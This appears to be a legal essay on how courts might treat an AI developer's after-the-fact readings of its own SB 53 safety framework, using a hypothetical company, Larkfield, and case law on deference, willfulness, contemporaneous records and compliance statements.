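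The Labor Department was also not a party to *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham Corp* (2012), but this time the Supreme Court refused to defer to it. Michael Christopher and Frank Buchanan visited doctors for a drug company to persuade them to prescribe its products. They spent about 40 hours a week on these visits and another 10 to 20 on events and other tasks. Each earned more than $70,000 a year on average, with no overtime pay. The law does not require overtime pay for an "outside salesman." But patients could get these drugs only by prescription, so the most either man could get from a doctor was a nonbinding commitment to prescribe them.

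Drug companies had treated such employees as salesmen for decades, and in recent years had employed more than 90,000 of them. The Labor Department raised no objection until 2009, when it began filing briefs in lawsuits between the companies and their employees. It first argued that a salesman must be directly involved in a completed transaction. Once the case reached the Supreme Court, it argued instead that he must transfer ownership of the goods.

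The Court voted five to four not to defer. It thought deference would expose the company to potentially massive liability for conduct well before the department announced its view. The department's long inaction had also given the industry good reason to think it was obeying the law. The law firm Wiley Rein (2012) read the decision as ruling out deference "at least retrospectively," which would leave an agency free to announce a new reading and seek deference on later conduct.

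The Court had different objections in Bowen and Christopher. In Bowen, it doubted that the reading was the department's considered view. In Christopher, even a sincere reading would have surprised the company. Larkfield's internal memo in (a) helps with the first objection but not the second, because nobody outside Larkfield could have seen it. Cory Andrews of the Washington Legal Foundation, which had filed a brief opposing the Labor Department's view, complained of agencies that upset settled expectations "under the pretense of 'reinterpreting' existing regulations." People who relied on a published framework could make a similar complaint about a developer that privately decides its commitment is weaker than it looked.

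### Losing deference without losing the argument

An agency that fails one of these conditions loses the extra weight that deference would have given its reading. Its lawyers can still argue for the reading, and the judge can still agree. The limits in *Kisor* are therefore much less strict than the Chenery principle, under which a court may have to disregard a late reason.

The Supreme Court did consider the Medicare department's argument in Bowen, but concluded that "adjustments" meant corrections to individual hospitals' payments, not changes to the general formula. In Christopher, after refusing to defer, the Court still asked whether the Labor Department's reading was persuasive. It found the reading unpersuasive, partly because the statute's definition of "sale" includes sending goods to someone else to sell, which does not transfer ownership. The Court then interpreted the law itself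 and ruled for the drug company. Kisor's own case shows that an agency can also win without deference. After the case returned to the appeals court, the judges decided in 2020 that "relevant" had only one reasonable meaning, the VA's, and Kisor lost again.

When an official reading does not control the outcome, courts weigh it under the standard from *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), a case about overtime pay for nights employees spent waiting for fire alarms. The weight of the reading depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how good its reasoning is, whether it has been consistent, and anything else that gives the reading "power to persuade." A late reading will often do badly on thoroughness and consistency, but a judge can still give it credit for good reasoning.

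The justices disagreed about how much difference deference makes. Roberts thought that when the new conditions required a judge to defer, it would usually be unreasonable not to be persuaded by the agency's reading anyway. Gorsuch objected that deference matters only when the judge thinks another reading is better, and that it then favors the government, which may itself be a party. He thought the majority's conditions had turned the doctrine into "a paper tiger" and wanted to abolish it.

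The Court did abolish Chevron, the equivalent doctrine for statutes, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges may still consult an agency's interpretation of a statute, and the Court thought it could be especially useful if the agency adopted it around the time the statute was passed and has kept it since. A judge can weigh that timing and consistency with other evidence of what the statute means.

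*Loper Bright* did not overrule *Kisor*, but it makes *Kisor* look less secure. Kagan had defended deference in *Kisor* by presuming that Congress wants agencies to resolve ambiguities in their rules, and in *Loper Bright* (2024) the Court rejected a similar presumption about statutes. However, Roberts, who wrote the *Loper Bright* opinion, had said in *Kisor* that the two kinds of deference raise distinct issues.

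### Whether a developer has any claim to deference

None of these cases requires a California court to defer to a private company. Larkfield would have to argue that the reasons for deferring to agencies apply to it too. Kagan gave several, though only three other justices joined that part of her opinion.

Authorship is the reason for deference that fits a developer best. Kagan wrote, "Want to know what a rule means? Ask its author." Larkfield's staff wrote the framework and may remember which cases they had in mind. Expertise also helps Larkfield on some questions. If the dispute were about whether a test result crossed the framework's threshold for hacking ability, its engineers would probably understand the threshold better than a judge would. They have less of an advantage in deciding whether 200 customers doing ordinary work count as deployment.

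Kagan's other reasons for deferring to agencies fit Larkfield badly. Agencies answer to the president, who answers to voters, while Larkfield's executives answer to its shareholders. Deferring to an agency can give a regulation one meaning across the country, whereas a framework governs only the company that wrote it. Kagan also reasoned that when Congress lets an agency write rules, it probably wants the agency to fill in the gaps. California did let developers write their own frameworks, but an agency fills gaps in rules for other people, while Larkfield would be deciding whether it owes a fine.

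Kisor had argued, drawing on a 1996 article by the legal scholar John Manning, that deference also encourages agencies to write vague rules and choose a meaning later. Kagan replied that there was hardly even anecdotal evidence for this, and that agencies have strong reasons to be clear. They want people to comply, regulated companies press them for precision, and a later administration could exploit any vagueness.

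A developer faces much weaker pressure of this kind. It regulates itself, so it has little reason to demand a stricter or more precise promise. Its future managers may welcome the discretion that vague wording gives them. Deference would therefore be more likely to encourage vagueness in safety frameworks than in federal regulations.

Larkfield might borrow an argument from *Auer*. The police officers in that case wanted the Labor Department to interpret its exemption narrowly, against employers. Justice Antonin Scalia answered that this would make little sense, because the department was free to write its regulations as broadly as it liked, within the limits of the statute. Larkfield was likewise free to promise less, such as that the safeguards would be in place "before general release." But then it would have had to publish the weaker promise and face any criticism. If a court deferred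 to a milder reading of the stronger words, Larkfield would keep the credit for the stronger promise without having to meet it.

The Attorney General has no better claim to deference. In *Martin*, the Court relied on the fact that the Labor Department had both written and enforced the respirator rule. California's Attorney General did not write Larkfield's framework and has no general power to make rules under SB 53, so *Martin* is weak support for deferring to a reading that a prosecutor first states in a complaint. The Court also stressed that it was deciding only who interprets workplace safety rules.

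The better view, then, is that the judge should defer to neither side, so the fifth condition in Kisor has no deference to remove. The Attorney General could still call Larkfield's brief in (b) a convenient litigating position, and that might make the judge read it more skeptically. But if the brief's reading of "deployment" is the best one, Larkfield should win.

A legislature could give developers a right to deference, or a company might try to create one through a clause in its framework that lets its chief safety officer settle disputed meanings. Employee benefit plans can include a similar clause. Since *Firestone Tire & Rubber Co. v. Bruch* (1989), federal courts have generally accepted a plan administrator's reasonable interpretation if the plan gives the administrator discretion to interpret it, though they take any conflict of interest into account. A court might not honor a developer's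 clause in a penalty case, because that would come close to letting the company judge its own compliance.

If a court did honor it, the limits in Kisor would help decide which readings deserve deference. The reading in (a) would have a reasonable claim to it, because Larkfield adopted that reading before acting and before anyone accused the company. The readings in (b) and (c) would not, nor would the one in (d), which contradicts what the company concluded in March. A court might even defer only to readings that the developer had published. Kagan observed that the doctrine gives an agency "a strong incentive to circulate its interpretations early and widely," and an internal memo gives the public no warning.

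### A reading from January and a reading from March

When American judges praise a "contemporaneous" interpretation, they usually mean one made around the time the text was written. Larkfield's March memo is contemporaneous with the safety decision, but it was written two months after the framework. The gap could be much longer if a company wrote its framework years before the decision.

Suppose a drafter had written a note in January explaining that "deployment" meant general release. That note would be good evidence of the word's meaning, for the reasons the Court gave in Loper Bright. The drafters were choosing the words at the time and did not yet know which model or customers the definition would affect. Kagan likewise thought that an author's insight counts most soon after the writing, and less when much time has passed or the author never considered the problem.

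The March memo is weaker evidence of what the framework meant in January. Its author may not have helped write the framework, and by then Larkfield knew what it would lose by waiting for the safeguards. But the memo is better evidence than the January note that the company considered the question before it acted. If Larkfield has a claim to deference, that matters a great deal, because the judge has to know whether the company exercised any judgment when it released the model. If it has no such claim, the memo should get the weight its reasoning deserves, and perhaps a little more because it predates the dispute. Contract law also gives more weight to the parties' conduct when it predates the dispute.

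If Larkfield classified a limited preview as deployment in the January note but not in the March memo, it would have trouble under either approach. The Supreme Court has only rarely deferred to an agency reading that conflicts with an earlier one. A judge who owed Larkfield no deference would probably trust the January note over the memo, because Larkfield wrote the note before it had 200 customers waiting.

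## What a developer's reading is offered to prove

Larkfield's brief might contain the sentence "Larkfield understood 'deployment' to mean general release." That could be a claim about what the word means in the framework, a claim that in March somebody at Larkfield made a decision the framework required, or a claim about what the company believed, which might excuse it or reduce what it owes. A lawyer can switch between these claims without changing the sentence, but the date of the reading matters very differently for each.

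### The meaning of "deployment"

Either side can raise a new argument about the text in court, just as the driver could point to the parking sign at her hearing. Suppose the framework uses "general release" in one section and "deployment" in another. The contrast suggests that the terms mean different things, which weakens Larkfield's case. That contrast has been in the document since January, no matter who noticed it first.

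California's Civil Code has a tie-breaking rule for contracts that also applies regardless of timing. If a term is still uncertain after the court has applied the other rules of interpretation, the court reads it against the party that caused the uncertainty. A judge who borrowed that rule would read "deployment" against Larkfield in all four versions of the story. Larkfield could reply that courts traditionally read penalty provisions narrowly, in favor of the accused, but it would then be seeking to benefit from an ambiguity it created.

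Timing matters in contract law when the evidence is how the parties behaved. In *Old Colony Trust v. Omaha* (1913), the Supreme Court had to decide whether an electric light company's right to run wires through Omaha's streets also let it supply electricity for power and heat. The city argued that it did not, but had gone along with the wider business for years. The Court wrote that the way parties interpret a contract in practice, over a considerable period before any controversy, has "great, if not controlling, influence."

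California follows a similar rule. In *City of Hope v. Genentech* (2008), a medical center and a biotechnology company disagreed over which products their 1976 contract required the company to pay royalties on. The California Supreme Court upheld an award of about $300 million for breach of contract. It explained that courts can use a party's conduct between signing and the dispute to resolve an ambiguity, because that conduct may reveal what the parties meant.

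These cases concern evidence, and they do not stop anyone from making a new argument about the text. They also apply only loosely to a safety framework, because a contract has two sides. Omaha's conduct counted against it because it had accepted the company's reading. Nobody outside Larkfield could accept or reject a reading in a private memo. Contract law mostly judges meaning by what each side showed the other, so an undisclosed intention counts for little.

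The March release also cannot serve as evidence that the framework allowed it, because any breach could then be defended by pointing to the breach itself. Conduct against Larkfield's own interest would be much more informative. If the company had kept an earlier model from a dozen customers for six weeks until the filter was running, a judge could fairly infer that it took "deployment" to include release to those customers.

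Having a memo, as in (a), or none, as in (b), therefore makes little difference to Larkfield's case on the meaning of "deployment". The October memo in (c) is a legal argument in the form of a company document, and a judge can accept its reasoning while ignoring its claim about what everyone had always understood. The memo in (d) hurts Larkfield, because people rarely read a rule against their employer's interest without a reason, but its author may have been overcautious. If the judge concludes that "deployment" means general release, Larkfield complied with its framework and owes nothing for a breach, even though its own staff thought the release was one.

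### A decision that somebody had to make

A framework can also make a release depend on a named person's judgment, as in the earlier example of a chief safety officer who had to find the remaining risk acceptable. SB 53 makes such commitments likely because every framework must describe a review that is "part of the decision to deploy" a model. A review done with lawyers a year later is not part of that decision.

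Suppose Larkfield's framework had one more sentence: "Before giving any outside party access to a model, the chief safety officer determines whether this is a deployment." The court would have to find out what the officer did in March, as well as what "deployment" means.

In (a), Larkfield has a strong position if the executive the framework names read the memo and approved the release. If the head of sales approved it and she never saw the memo, nobody made the required determination, even if the memo was well reasoned. In (b), even the more favorable history might not be enough. Everyone in the room may have assumed that 200 customers did not count, but that would not be a determination by the named executive.

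The memo in (c) has the same weakness, since it describes what Larkfield "had always understood" rather than anything the chief safety officer decided. She could still testify that she considered the question in March and answered it aloud. That would be new testimony about an earlier decision, and the court would have to decide whether to believe her. In (d), if she adopted the memo, she determined that the release *was* a deployment, so the safeguards were required even if the judge would have agreed with the brief.

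A late reading can still help Larkfield with one part of this dispute. Its lawyers could argue that the added sentence did not require a determination for customers who already had access to an earlier model. That argument rests on the text, so it does not matter when they make it. They could also argue that the chief safety officer would certainly have approved the release if anyone had asked her. That would not cure the breach, but it might make it less serious.

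### Safeco: a reasonable mistake

Laws often make liability, or the amount a defendant owes, depend on what the defendant knew or intended. Over sixteen years, the Supreme Court decided three cases in which a company defended itself by pointing to a reading of the law, or another legal defense, that was reasonable but wrong.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007) concerned a federal law that requires a company to notify a consumer when it takes an "adverse action" against them because of a credit report. For insurers, adverse actions include "an increase in any charge" for insurance that a person has or is applying for. Safeco used credit reports to set prices for new customers. It offered Charles Burr and Shannon Massey higher rates than its best ones and sent them no notice.

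The customers filed a proposed class action against Safeco. If Safeco had been negligent, they could recover only their actual losses. If it had acted "willfully," each could get between $100 and $1,000 without proving any loss, and possibly punitive damages. Across a large class, those amounts would add up quickly.

Safeco argued that a first price cannot be an "increase" because there is no earlier price to compare it with. The trial judge agreed, but the appeals court did not, and it wanted to examine how insurers had arrived at their readings of the law. In its view, an insurer that had tried diligently and in good faith to follow the law would not be reckless, but one that relied on "creative lawyering that provides indefensible answers" might be.

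The U.S. Supreme Court rejected Safeco's reading. It adopted the government's example of a gas station owner who charges customers he dislikes more than the posted price. A driver charged more on a first visit still pays an increased price. The Court also held that "willfully" covers reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. But Safeco had not been reckless, because its reading had some basis in the statute's words and neither the appeals courts nor the Federal Trade Commission had given guidance against it. The law firm WilmerHale predicted in *Supreme Court Decision Regarding Standard for “Willful” Violations of the FCRA*, published the next day, that the ruling would be extremely helpful to companies accused of willful violations.

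Safeco seems to have really held its reading. In a separate opinion in *Safeco Insurance Company of America v. Burr*, Justice Clarence Thomas (2007) wrote that the company had sent new customers no notices *because* it took this position. Its case therefore resembled version (a) more than version (b), at least in what the company believed. But *Safeco* was easy to take as permission to find the reasonable reading later, because a footnote suggested that a company's actual intent did not matter if its reading was reasonable.

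### Halo: a defense built for trial

The Court considered a case closer to (b) in patent law. A judge can award up to three times the ordinary damages for patent infringement, but an appeals court had reserved these higher awards for infringers who were objectively reckless. Under that test, an infringer whose lawyers raised a substantial defense at trial did not count as reckless, even if the defense failed and nobody had thought of it during the infringement.

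*Halo Electronics v. Pulse Electronics* (2016) decided two disputes together. In the first, Halo wrote to its competitor Pulse twice in 2002, offering to license patents on electronic components. A Pulse engineer concluded that the patents were invalid, and Pulse kept selling its products. A jury later found that Pulse had infringed and had very probably done so willfully. The trial judge refused to increase the damages because Pulse's defense at trial had not been baseless.

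The second dispute was over a device that sprays and suctions tissue during surgery. The jury heard that Zimmer had all but told its designers to copy Stryker's products and had chosen to worry about the legal consequences later. It awarded Stryker $70 million in lost profits. The judge added $6.1 million and tripled the total, to more than $228 million. The appeals court reversed the tripling because Zimmer had raised reasonable defenses at trial.

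The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the test. Under it, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote, someone who plundered a patent could escape extra damages "solely on the strength of his attorney's ingenuity." Courts generally judge how blameworthy people are by what they knew when they acted. Roberts read *Safeco* the same way, and found nothing in it suggesting that courts should consider facts a defendant neither knew nor had reason to know at the time.

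The ruling did not limit the arguments Pulse and Zimmer could make about whether they had infringed. A defense first devised for trial would have defeated the whole claim had it been correct, but once it failed, it could not also prove that the company had acted innocently. Pulse had a much better argument for its innocence than Zimmer, because its engineer had considered the patents before the company continued selling.

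### SuperValu: knowing what an ambiguous phrase means

In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court extended this reasoning to readings of an ambiguous legal phrase. The False Claims Act penalizes anyone who "knowingly" submits a false claim for government money and lets private whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf. Federal health programs often pay a pharmacy no more than its "usual and customary" price for a drug.

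In 2006, Walmart began selling a month's supply of many drugs for $4. The supermarket chain SuperValu responded by matching competitors' prices for customers who asked, and it automatically charged them the same price for refills. According to the whistleblowers, for 44 of its 50 best-selling prescription drugs, more than half of SuperValu's cash sales in 2012 were at these discounted prices. SuperValu still reported its higher retail prices as "usual and customary."

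There was evidence that SuperValu knew "usual and customary" prices meant discounted prices. A company that manages drug benefits had notified it of this in 2006. SuperValu's executives called the discount program a "stealthy approach" in emails and worried about the integrity of the prices they reported. Relying on *Safeco*, the appeals court held that SuperValu could not have acted knowingly despite this evidence, because a reasonable person could have taken the phrase to mean retail prices, whether or not anyone at SuperValu did.

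The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) urged the Supreme Court to reverse, arguing that post hoc rationales should not cancel out proof of what a company knew. The justices agreed unanimously. Thomas, writing for the Court, explained that what SuperValu thought when it submitted its claims mattered, not what it may have thought afterward. He distinguished *Safeco* because it interpreted a different statute with a different word, "willfully," and denied that it had created a general safe harbor for any reasonable reading.

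SuperValu also argued that nobody can *know* what an ambiguous phrase means, and that it could at most have guessed correctly. Thomas answered with the example of a road sign that reads "Drive Only Reasonable Speeds." A driver may have no idea from the sign alone what speeds it allows. But suppose a police officer has told him that anything over 50 miles an hour is unreasonable, and the cars around him are going 48. If the same officer stops him for going 80, he can hardly argue that someone else might have understood the sign differently.

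SB 53's definition of "deploy" resembles the officer's warning because it gave Larkfield notice of how the legislature used the word, even if the definition does not control the framework. Safeco had no comparable guidance when it adopted its reading.

One phrase in the opinion could help Larkfield's lawyers. Thomas excluded readings that a defendant "did not believe or have reason to believe" at the time. In (b), they could argue that Larkfield had reason to believe in March that a limited preview was not deployment, given how software companies talk, even if nobody said so. The phrase could not help them in (d), because the memo shows that somebody at Larkfield believed the opposite.

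### What happened to SuperValu

The Supreme Court did not decide what SuperValu had believed. Back in the trial court, the judge ruled before trial that SuperValu's claims had been false and that the falsity was material, according to Dorsey & Whitney's *SuperValu* (2025). That left a jury to decide whether the company had acted knowingly and whether the government had lost money. At the three-week trial, employees testified that they had not thought matched prices were the "usual and customary" ones, as Winston & Strawn's *Federal Jury Finds No Liability for SuperValu in FCA Case* reports.

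The jury evidently did not accept this defense. On March 5, 2025, it found that SuperValu had knowingly submitted false claims but that they had caused the government no damages, according to Arnold & Porter's *No Cause for Concern* (2025). The court entered judgment for SuperValu. The whistleblowers argued that the company still owed a civil penalty for each false claim. The judge refused them a new trial, Bloomberg Law's *SuperValu Stops Whistleblowers’ Bid for New Trial in Fraud Case* (2025) reported in November.

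Both sides appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, backed SuperValu in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Chamber of Commerce of the United States*. A panel of the appeals court has since heard argument on whether the company can owe penalties without damages. The penalties could run to billions of dollars, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Mulls FCA Penalties For SuperValu Without Damages*, and one judge called the potential total "mind-boggling."

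The verdict should give a developer little comfort. The jury found against SuperValu on what it believed, and the company has won so far because the jury found no damages. SB 53's penalty clause does not mention damages, so the Attorney General might not have to show that the March release hurt anyone.

### A false statement about compliance

SB 53 bans a large developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about whether it has carried out or complied with its framework. The ban does not cover a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances." A developer that relies on its reading of the framework therefore qualifies for this exception only if it believed that reading when it made the statement and had a sensible basis for believing it.

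Developers cannot easily avoid making such statements, because SB 53 requires them. A large developer must publish a report on each new model before or when deploying it. The report must summarize the company's risk assessments and the other steps it took to fulfill the framework's requirements. Suppose Larkfield's June report states, "Both safeguards were running before deployment."

If the March release was a deployment, that sentence is false. Larkfield might say it was only giving an opinion about what a word means. SuperValu tried a similar defense, based on an old rule that a false statement of law is not fraud. The U.S. Supreme Court compared the company to a plumber who falsely tells a homeowner that his work complied with state law. The plumber is making a claim about the pipes as well as the building code. Larkfield's sentence similarly implies that no customer had the model while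 the safeguards were off.

The relevant date here is June, when Larkfield made the statement, rather than the date of the release. Suppose nobody at Larkfield thought about the framework in March, but the employees who drafted the report noticed the problem in May, discussed it and sincerely concluded that a limited preview was not deployment. Their reading came too late to explain the release, but it would support the claim that they wrote the June statement in good faith.

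The exception also leaves unclear whose good faith counts. In (d), the person who wrote the June report may never have seen the March memo. SB 53 does not specify how to determine what a company believes when its employees disagree or do not talk to each other. A court would probably be unsympathetic to a developer that kept the memo from the people writing its public report.

Even if the judge decides that "deployment" means general release, the June sentence could still be a violation, because a misleading statement is enough. The sentence would be literally true, but an ordinary reader would conclude that nobody outside Larkfield had used the model without the safeguards. Larkfield could have avoided most of this risk by mentioning the 200 customers in the report and explaining why it did not count them.

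### Breaking the framework in good faith

The duty to comply with the framework has no good-faith exception. The California Legislature made a developer that "fails to comply" liable for a penalty without mentioning knowledge, intent or carelessness. According to a committee analysis from the California Assembly, legislators added the good-faith exception for statements in the same round of amendments that reduced the maximum penalty. They considered honest mistakes and chose to excuse them only in statements.

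Larkfield could argue that a court should require some fault anyway, because it is unfair to penalize a company for a reasonable reading of an unclear sentence. That argument has some force when the government wrote the rule, but less here, because Larkfield wrote the sentence and could have made it clear. On the more natural reading of SB 53, Larkfield can break its framework in good faith. In (a), the company would still be in breach if the judge decides that the March release was a deployment, even though it had a careful memo and an executive read it.

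Larkfield could also be charged with publishing the model report too late, and its reading of its framework may be no help against that charge. The deadline depends on the statute's own definition of "deploy." If the March release met that definition, the report was due in March, not June.

Larkfield's belief could still affect the size of the penalty for breaking the framework, which depends on the "severity of the violation." SB 53 does not define severity. California's unfair competition law, in the same code, lists the seriousness of the misconduct and the defendant's willfulness as separate factors, which suggests that severity might mean only how much danger the release created. That danger was the same in all four versions.

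The Attorney General would probably want belief to be irrelevant in (a) and relevant in (d), and Larkfield would probably want the reverse. A court would probably take belief into account, since a knowing breach seems worse than an honest mistake. If it does, *Halo* is the best guide, and the court should consider what Larkfield believed in March.

The table assumes the judge has already found that the March release was a deployment, so Larkfield broke its framework in every version and the June sentence was false.

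| Version | Good-faith exception for the June statement | Penalty for the March release, if belief counts |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Memo before the release, same argument in the brief | Available if the report's authors relied on the memo and its reading was reasonable | Probably lower |
| (b) No record, argument first made in the brief | Depends on what the authors believed in June, which the brief cannot show by itself | No reduction because of the brief alone |
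| (c) Memo written after the subpoena | The same, unless the court believes the memo's account of the past | No reduction unless the court believes the memo |
| (d) Memo before the release that contradicts the brief | Hard to claim, unless someone with authority had considered the memo and honestly rejected it | Probably higher |

If Larkfield gives the memo in (c) to the Attorney General, and the memo's claim about what the company had "always" understood is untrue, the company may have made a second false statement about its compliance. It would have trouble claiming that it made this one in good faith.

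## What would count as a record made at the time

Larkfield's March memo cannot settle what "deployment" means, but it could support a claim of good faith or show that an executive made a required decision. An email or a checklist might do the same, while some documents written at the time deserve no credit. SB 53 does not define a decision record, so a court would have to decide which documents count. The court should ask when the document was written, who adopted it and with what authority, whether it states a reading of the framework or only a result, and whether its author was preparing for a dispute.

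### Four tests for a decision record

The document has to exist while the company can still act on it. Suppose Larkfield's executive approved the preview on March 3, a staff member finished the memo on March 8, and customers got access on March 10. If the executive read the memo while she could still call off the release, the memo belongs in the decision record. If her approval was already final, the memo only explains a decision she had made without it. A note from the day after the release also comes too late, though it would be more believable than the October memo because no subpoena had arrived yet.

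A message shows the company's reading of its framework only if someone with power over the release adopted that reading. Employees of a large developer probably argue about the framework in chat all the time, so after an accusation, a lawyer searching those messages could find somebody who had held almost any reading. A one-line reply is enough to adopt a reading, such as "Agreed, go ahead on that basis." If the framework gives the decision to a particular officer, the reply has to come from that officer.

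A record can meet both of these conditions and still leave out how the company read its framework. A launch checklist might contain the entry "Deployment safeguards: not applicable," followed by the executive's initials. She may have thought that 200 selected customers were not a deployment, that the model fell short of the framework's threshold for hacking ability, or that trusted customers did not need the safeguards. The following February, Larkfield's lawyers could pick whichever explanation suited them. In the DACA case, the department could elaborate only on the reason it had originally given, and this checklist entry gives no reason. A better record would quote the disputed words, explain how the company read them, and include the reading it rejected, which shows that somebody noticed the ambiguity.

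### Records that companies write for court

It is harder to tell whether an author was preparing for a dispute. The best-known American case on this began on the night of December 25, 1940, when an accident at a railroad crossing in Massachusetts killed a woman and injured her husband. He sued, and the jury had to decide whether the crew had failed to ring a bell, blow a whistle or keep a light burning at the front of the train. Two days after the accident, the engineer had given a signed statement to a railroad official and a representative of a state commission. The engineer died before the trial, so the railroad offered his statement as evidence under a 1936 statute that let courts admit records made "in the regular course" of business.

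In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the trial judge was right to exclude the engineer's statement. Companies keep payrolls and bills of lading because they need them to operate, which makes those records fairly trustworthy. But his statement was mainly useful "in litigating, not in railroading," and the railroad could not change that by collecting such statements routinely. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, any company could regularly record its own version of its accidents and then use those records in court.

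Larkfield could run a system like that too. Before every release, a lawyer could write a memo finding that the framework allows the release, and an executive could sign the memo. It would have the right date, an authorized signature and a clearly stated reading. *Palmer* suggests asking what the company used the memo for besides litigation. In (a), the executive needed an answer to decide whether to ship, and she would have needed one even if nobody could ever sue. Larkfield's case would be stronger if earlier memos had sometimes delayed a release. If fifty memos in a row had approved the release, a judge might suspect that the company wrote them just to have them on file.

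A developer covered by SB 53 always knows that the Attorney General might sue. If that knowledge alone disqualified a record, no careful company could have one that counted. A document may also serve a purpose outside the lawsuit in which someone later offers it as evidence. The law review note *Evidence-Hearsay-Admissbility of Accident Reports Under the Federal Business Records Act* describes a case about a seaman who slipped on a walkway. His superior wrote a report that had to accompany the seaman's claim for government compensation. A trial judge excluded the report from a later suit against the contractor responsible for the walkway, and the appeals court ordered a new trial.

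*Palmer* applies only loosely to Larkfield's March memo. The Court was interpreting a federal statute on hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that its contents are true. The engineer's statement described a past event, and nobody could cross-examine him. The March memo advised an executive before she acted, and a court could admit it just to show what she had read. The October memo in (c) is closer to the engineer's statement, because it describes past events and was written after the company knew it was in trouble.

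### Deadlines for written reasons in other fields

American tax law penalizes some companies that fail to write down their reasoning early enough. When a multinational's American branch buys goods from its foreign parent, the two can set the price so that the profit falls where taxes are lower. The law therefore taxes them as if they had used the price that unrelated companies would have agreed on. The law accepts several methods for estimating that price, and a company facing an audit would like to choose among them afterward.

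The penalty rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions between persons described in section 482* (2002), makes waiting expensive. If the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) corrects a company's prices and this raises its taxable income by more than $5 million or 10% of its gross receipts, whichever is less, the company owes a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax. The rate rises to 40% if the increase exceeds $20 million or 20% of gross receipts, whichever is less.

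A company can keep an amount out of this calculation if it chose its method reasonably and has documents explaining why it chose that method and rejected the alternatives. With minor exceptions, the documents must exist when the company files its tax return, and it must hand them over within 30 days of a request. Without them, it also loses the usual defense that it had reasonable cause for its mistake.

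In one of the rule's examples, the IRS adds $20 million to the income of a company with $75 million in receipts. The company has proper documents for $18 million of the added income, so only $2 million counts and the company owes no penalty of this kind. Without the documents, the whole $20 million would count, which is more than 20% of receipts. At today's 21% corporate tax rate, the unpaid tax would be $4.2 million and the penalty about $1.7 million.

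A company with no documents can still argue that its prices were right. If it wins, it has no unpaid tax and so no penalty. The documents protect companies whose prices turn out to be wrong. A similar rule for AI developers would let Larkfield make any argument about "deployment," but would deny it leniency for an honest mistake if it had written nothing down.

The IRS can find a file inadequate. Its *Transfer pricing documentation best practices frequently asked questions (FAQs)* calls it unhelpful to write that a method was unavailable without explaining how the company found that out. In its example, a company's file cited an old finding that the company had no comparable license agreements of its own, but its legal department had a list of hundreds that the tax staff had never asked to see.

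The tax deadline is also more generous than it looks, because a company files its return months after it sets many of its prices. Larkfield's closest equivalent to a tax return is its June model report, which tells the public how it followed its framework. If Larkfield had the same deadline as a taxpayer, a reading it first worked out in May would count.

Hedge accounting rules set an earlier deadline. An airline might buy a contract that gains value when fuel prices rise, to offset the cost of fuel it will need next year. Ordinarily it must report gains and losses on the contract as they happen, which makes its profits more volatile. Hedge accounting lets it report them in the same period as the fuel cost. The American standard, ASC 815, requires the airline to document at the outset which contract hedges which purchase, what risk it covers and how the airline will judge whether the hedge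 works. Otherwise the airline could wait to see how prices moved before choosing which contracts to treat as hedges.

An airline that forgets this paperwork cannot use hedge accounting for the period before it wrote the documents, even if everyone there knew what the contract was for. This is harsher than the tax rule, but hedge accounting is an optional benefit, and companies know the condition in advance. Since 2017, the standard has let companies finish the first numerical test of a hedge somewhat later, provided they use data from the day the hedge began. They cannot use the extra time to choose what to hedge.

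The closest match to Larkfield's situation comes from nuclear power. The owner of a nuclear plant may make some changes without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to amend its license, and the owner decides whether a change qualifies. *Changes, tests, and experiments*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an amendment if, for example, a change would cause "more than a minimal increase" in how often a certain accident happens. Because people can reasonably disagree about what is minimal, the owner must keep a written evaluation explaining why it concluded that it did not need an amendment, and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. It must keep the records of changes to the plant itself until the license ends.

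In December 2012 Dominion, the owner of the Millstone plant in Connecticut, removed a system that helped keep outside power flowing to two reactors when the grid was unstable. Dominion and the company that owned the transmission lines had concluded that upgraded lines made the system unnecessary. After a preliminary screening, Dominion wrongly decided that the removal did not need a full evaluation. In May 2014 both reactors shut down and lost outside power.

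In *Millstone Power Station Units 2 and 3* (2015), a letter with a formal notice of violation, the NRC concluded that Dominion had needed a full evaluation and probably the agency's approval. Dominion had considered the question before acting, much as Larkfield did in (a), but it reached the wrong conclusion and was still in violation. The NRC considered a $70,000 penalty but did not propose one, partly because Dominion had a clean recent record and had taken reasonable steps to fix the problem. Under the agency's enforcement policy, an owner can get credit for writing the missing evaluation promptly once the problem comes to light, but the late evaluation counts as a repair and does not erase the violation.

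In July 2026, the NRC proposed what it called its "most comprehensive update to nuclear power plant licensing in decades." The proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would make two changes to the rule that Dominion broke. Owners could use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is minimal, and they could change some methods of analysis without NRC review. Both changes affect when an owner needs permission, but they leave in place its duty to write down why it thinks permission isn't needed.

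In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1996), the English Court of Appeal would not let a council rely on reasons it gave only after it was sued. The council had refused housing to a man because it found that he had made himself homeless intentionally, and a statute required it to give its reasons with the decision. When he sued, a housing officer swore a statement giving substantially different reasons. The court said that late evidence could be accepted if it clarified the original reasons, for instance by correcting a slip in the wording, but that courts should be very cautious about evidence that changed them.

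*R (Nash) v Chelsea College of Art and Design* (2001) took a more flexible approach to decisions where no statute requires reasons to accompany them. The judge asked whether the late reasons were consistent with the original ones, and whether they were clearly the reasons of the whole committee that made the decision. He also considered how late they came and whether there was a real risk that someone had written them afterward to support the result. Courts should be especially careful with reasons that appear after a lawsuit begins, and more tolerant of an explanation given in ordinary correspondence.

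*Nash* is the more useful comparison for Larkfield, which had no statutory duty to give reasons for its March release. Under *Nash*, a note that Larkfield sent to a puzzled customer in April would carry more weight than the October memo, although both were written after the release.

### What the law makes AI developers write down

California's SB 53 requires several documents that might show how developers interpret their own safety frameworks, although it does not require developers to record those interpretations.

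| Document | When | Who receives it | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Before or when a large developer deploys a new or substantially modified model | The public | Summaries of risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps taken under the framework |
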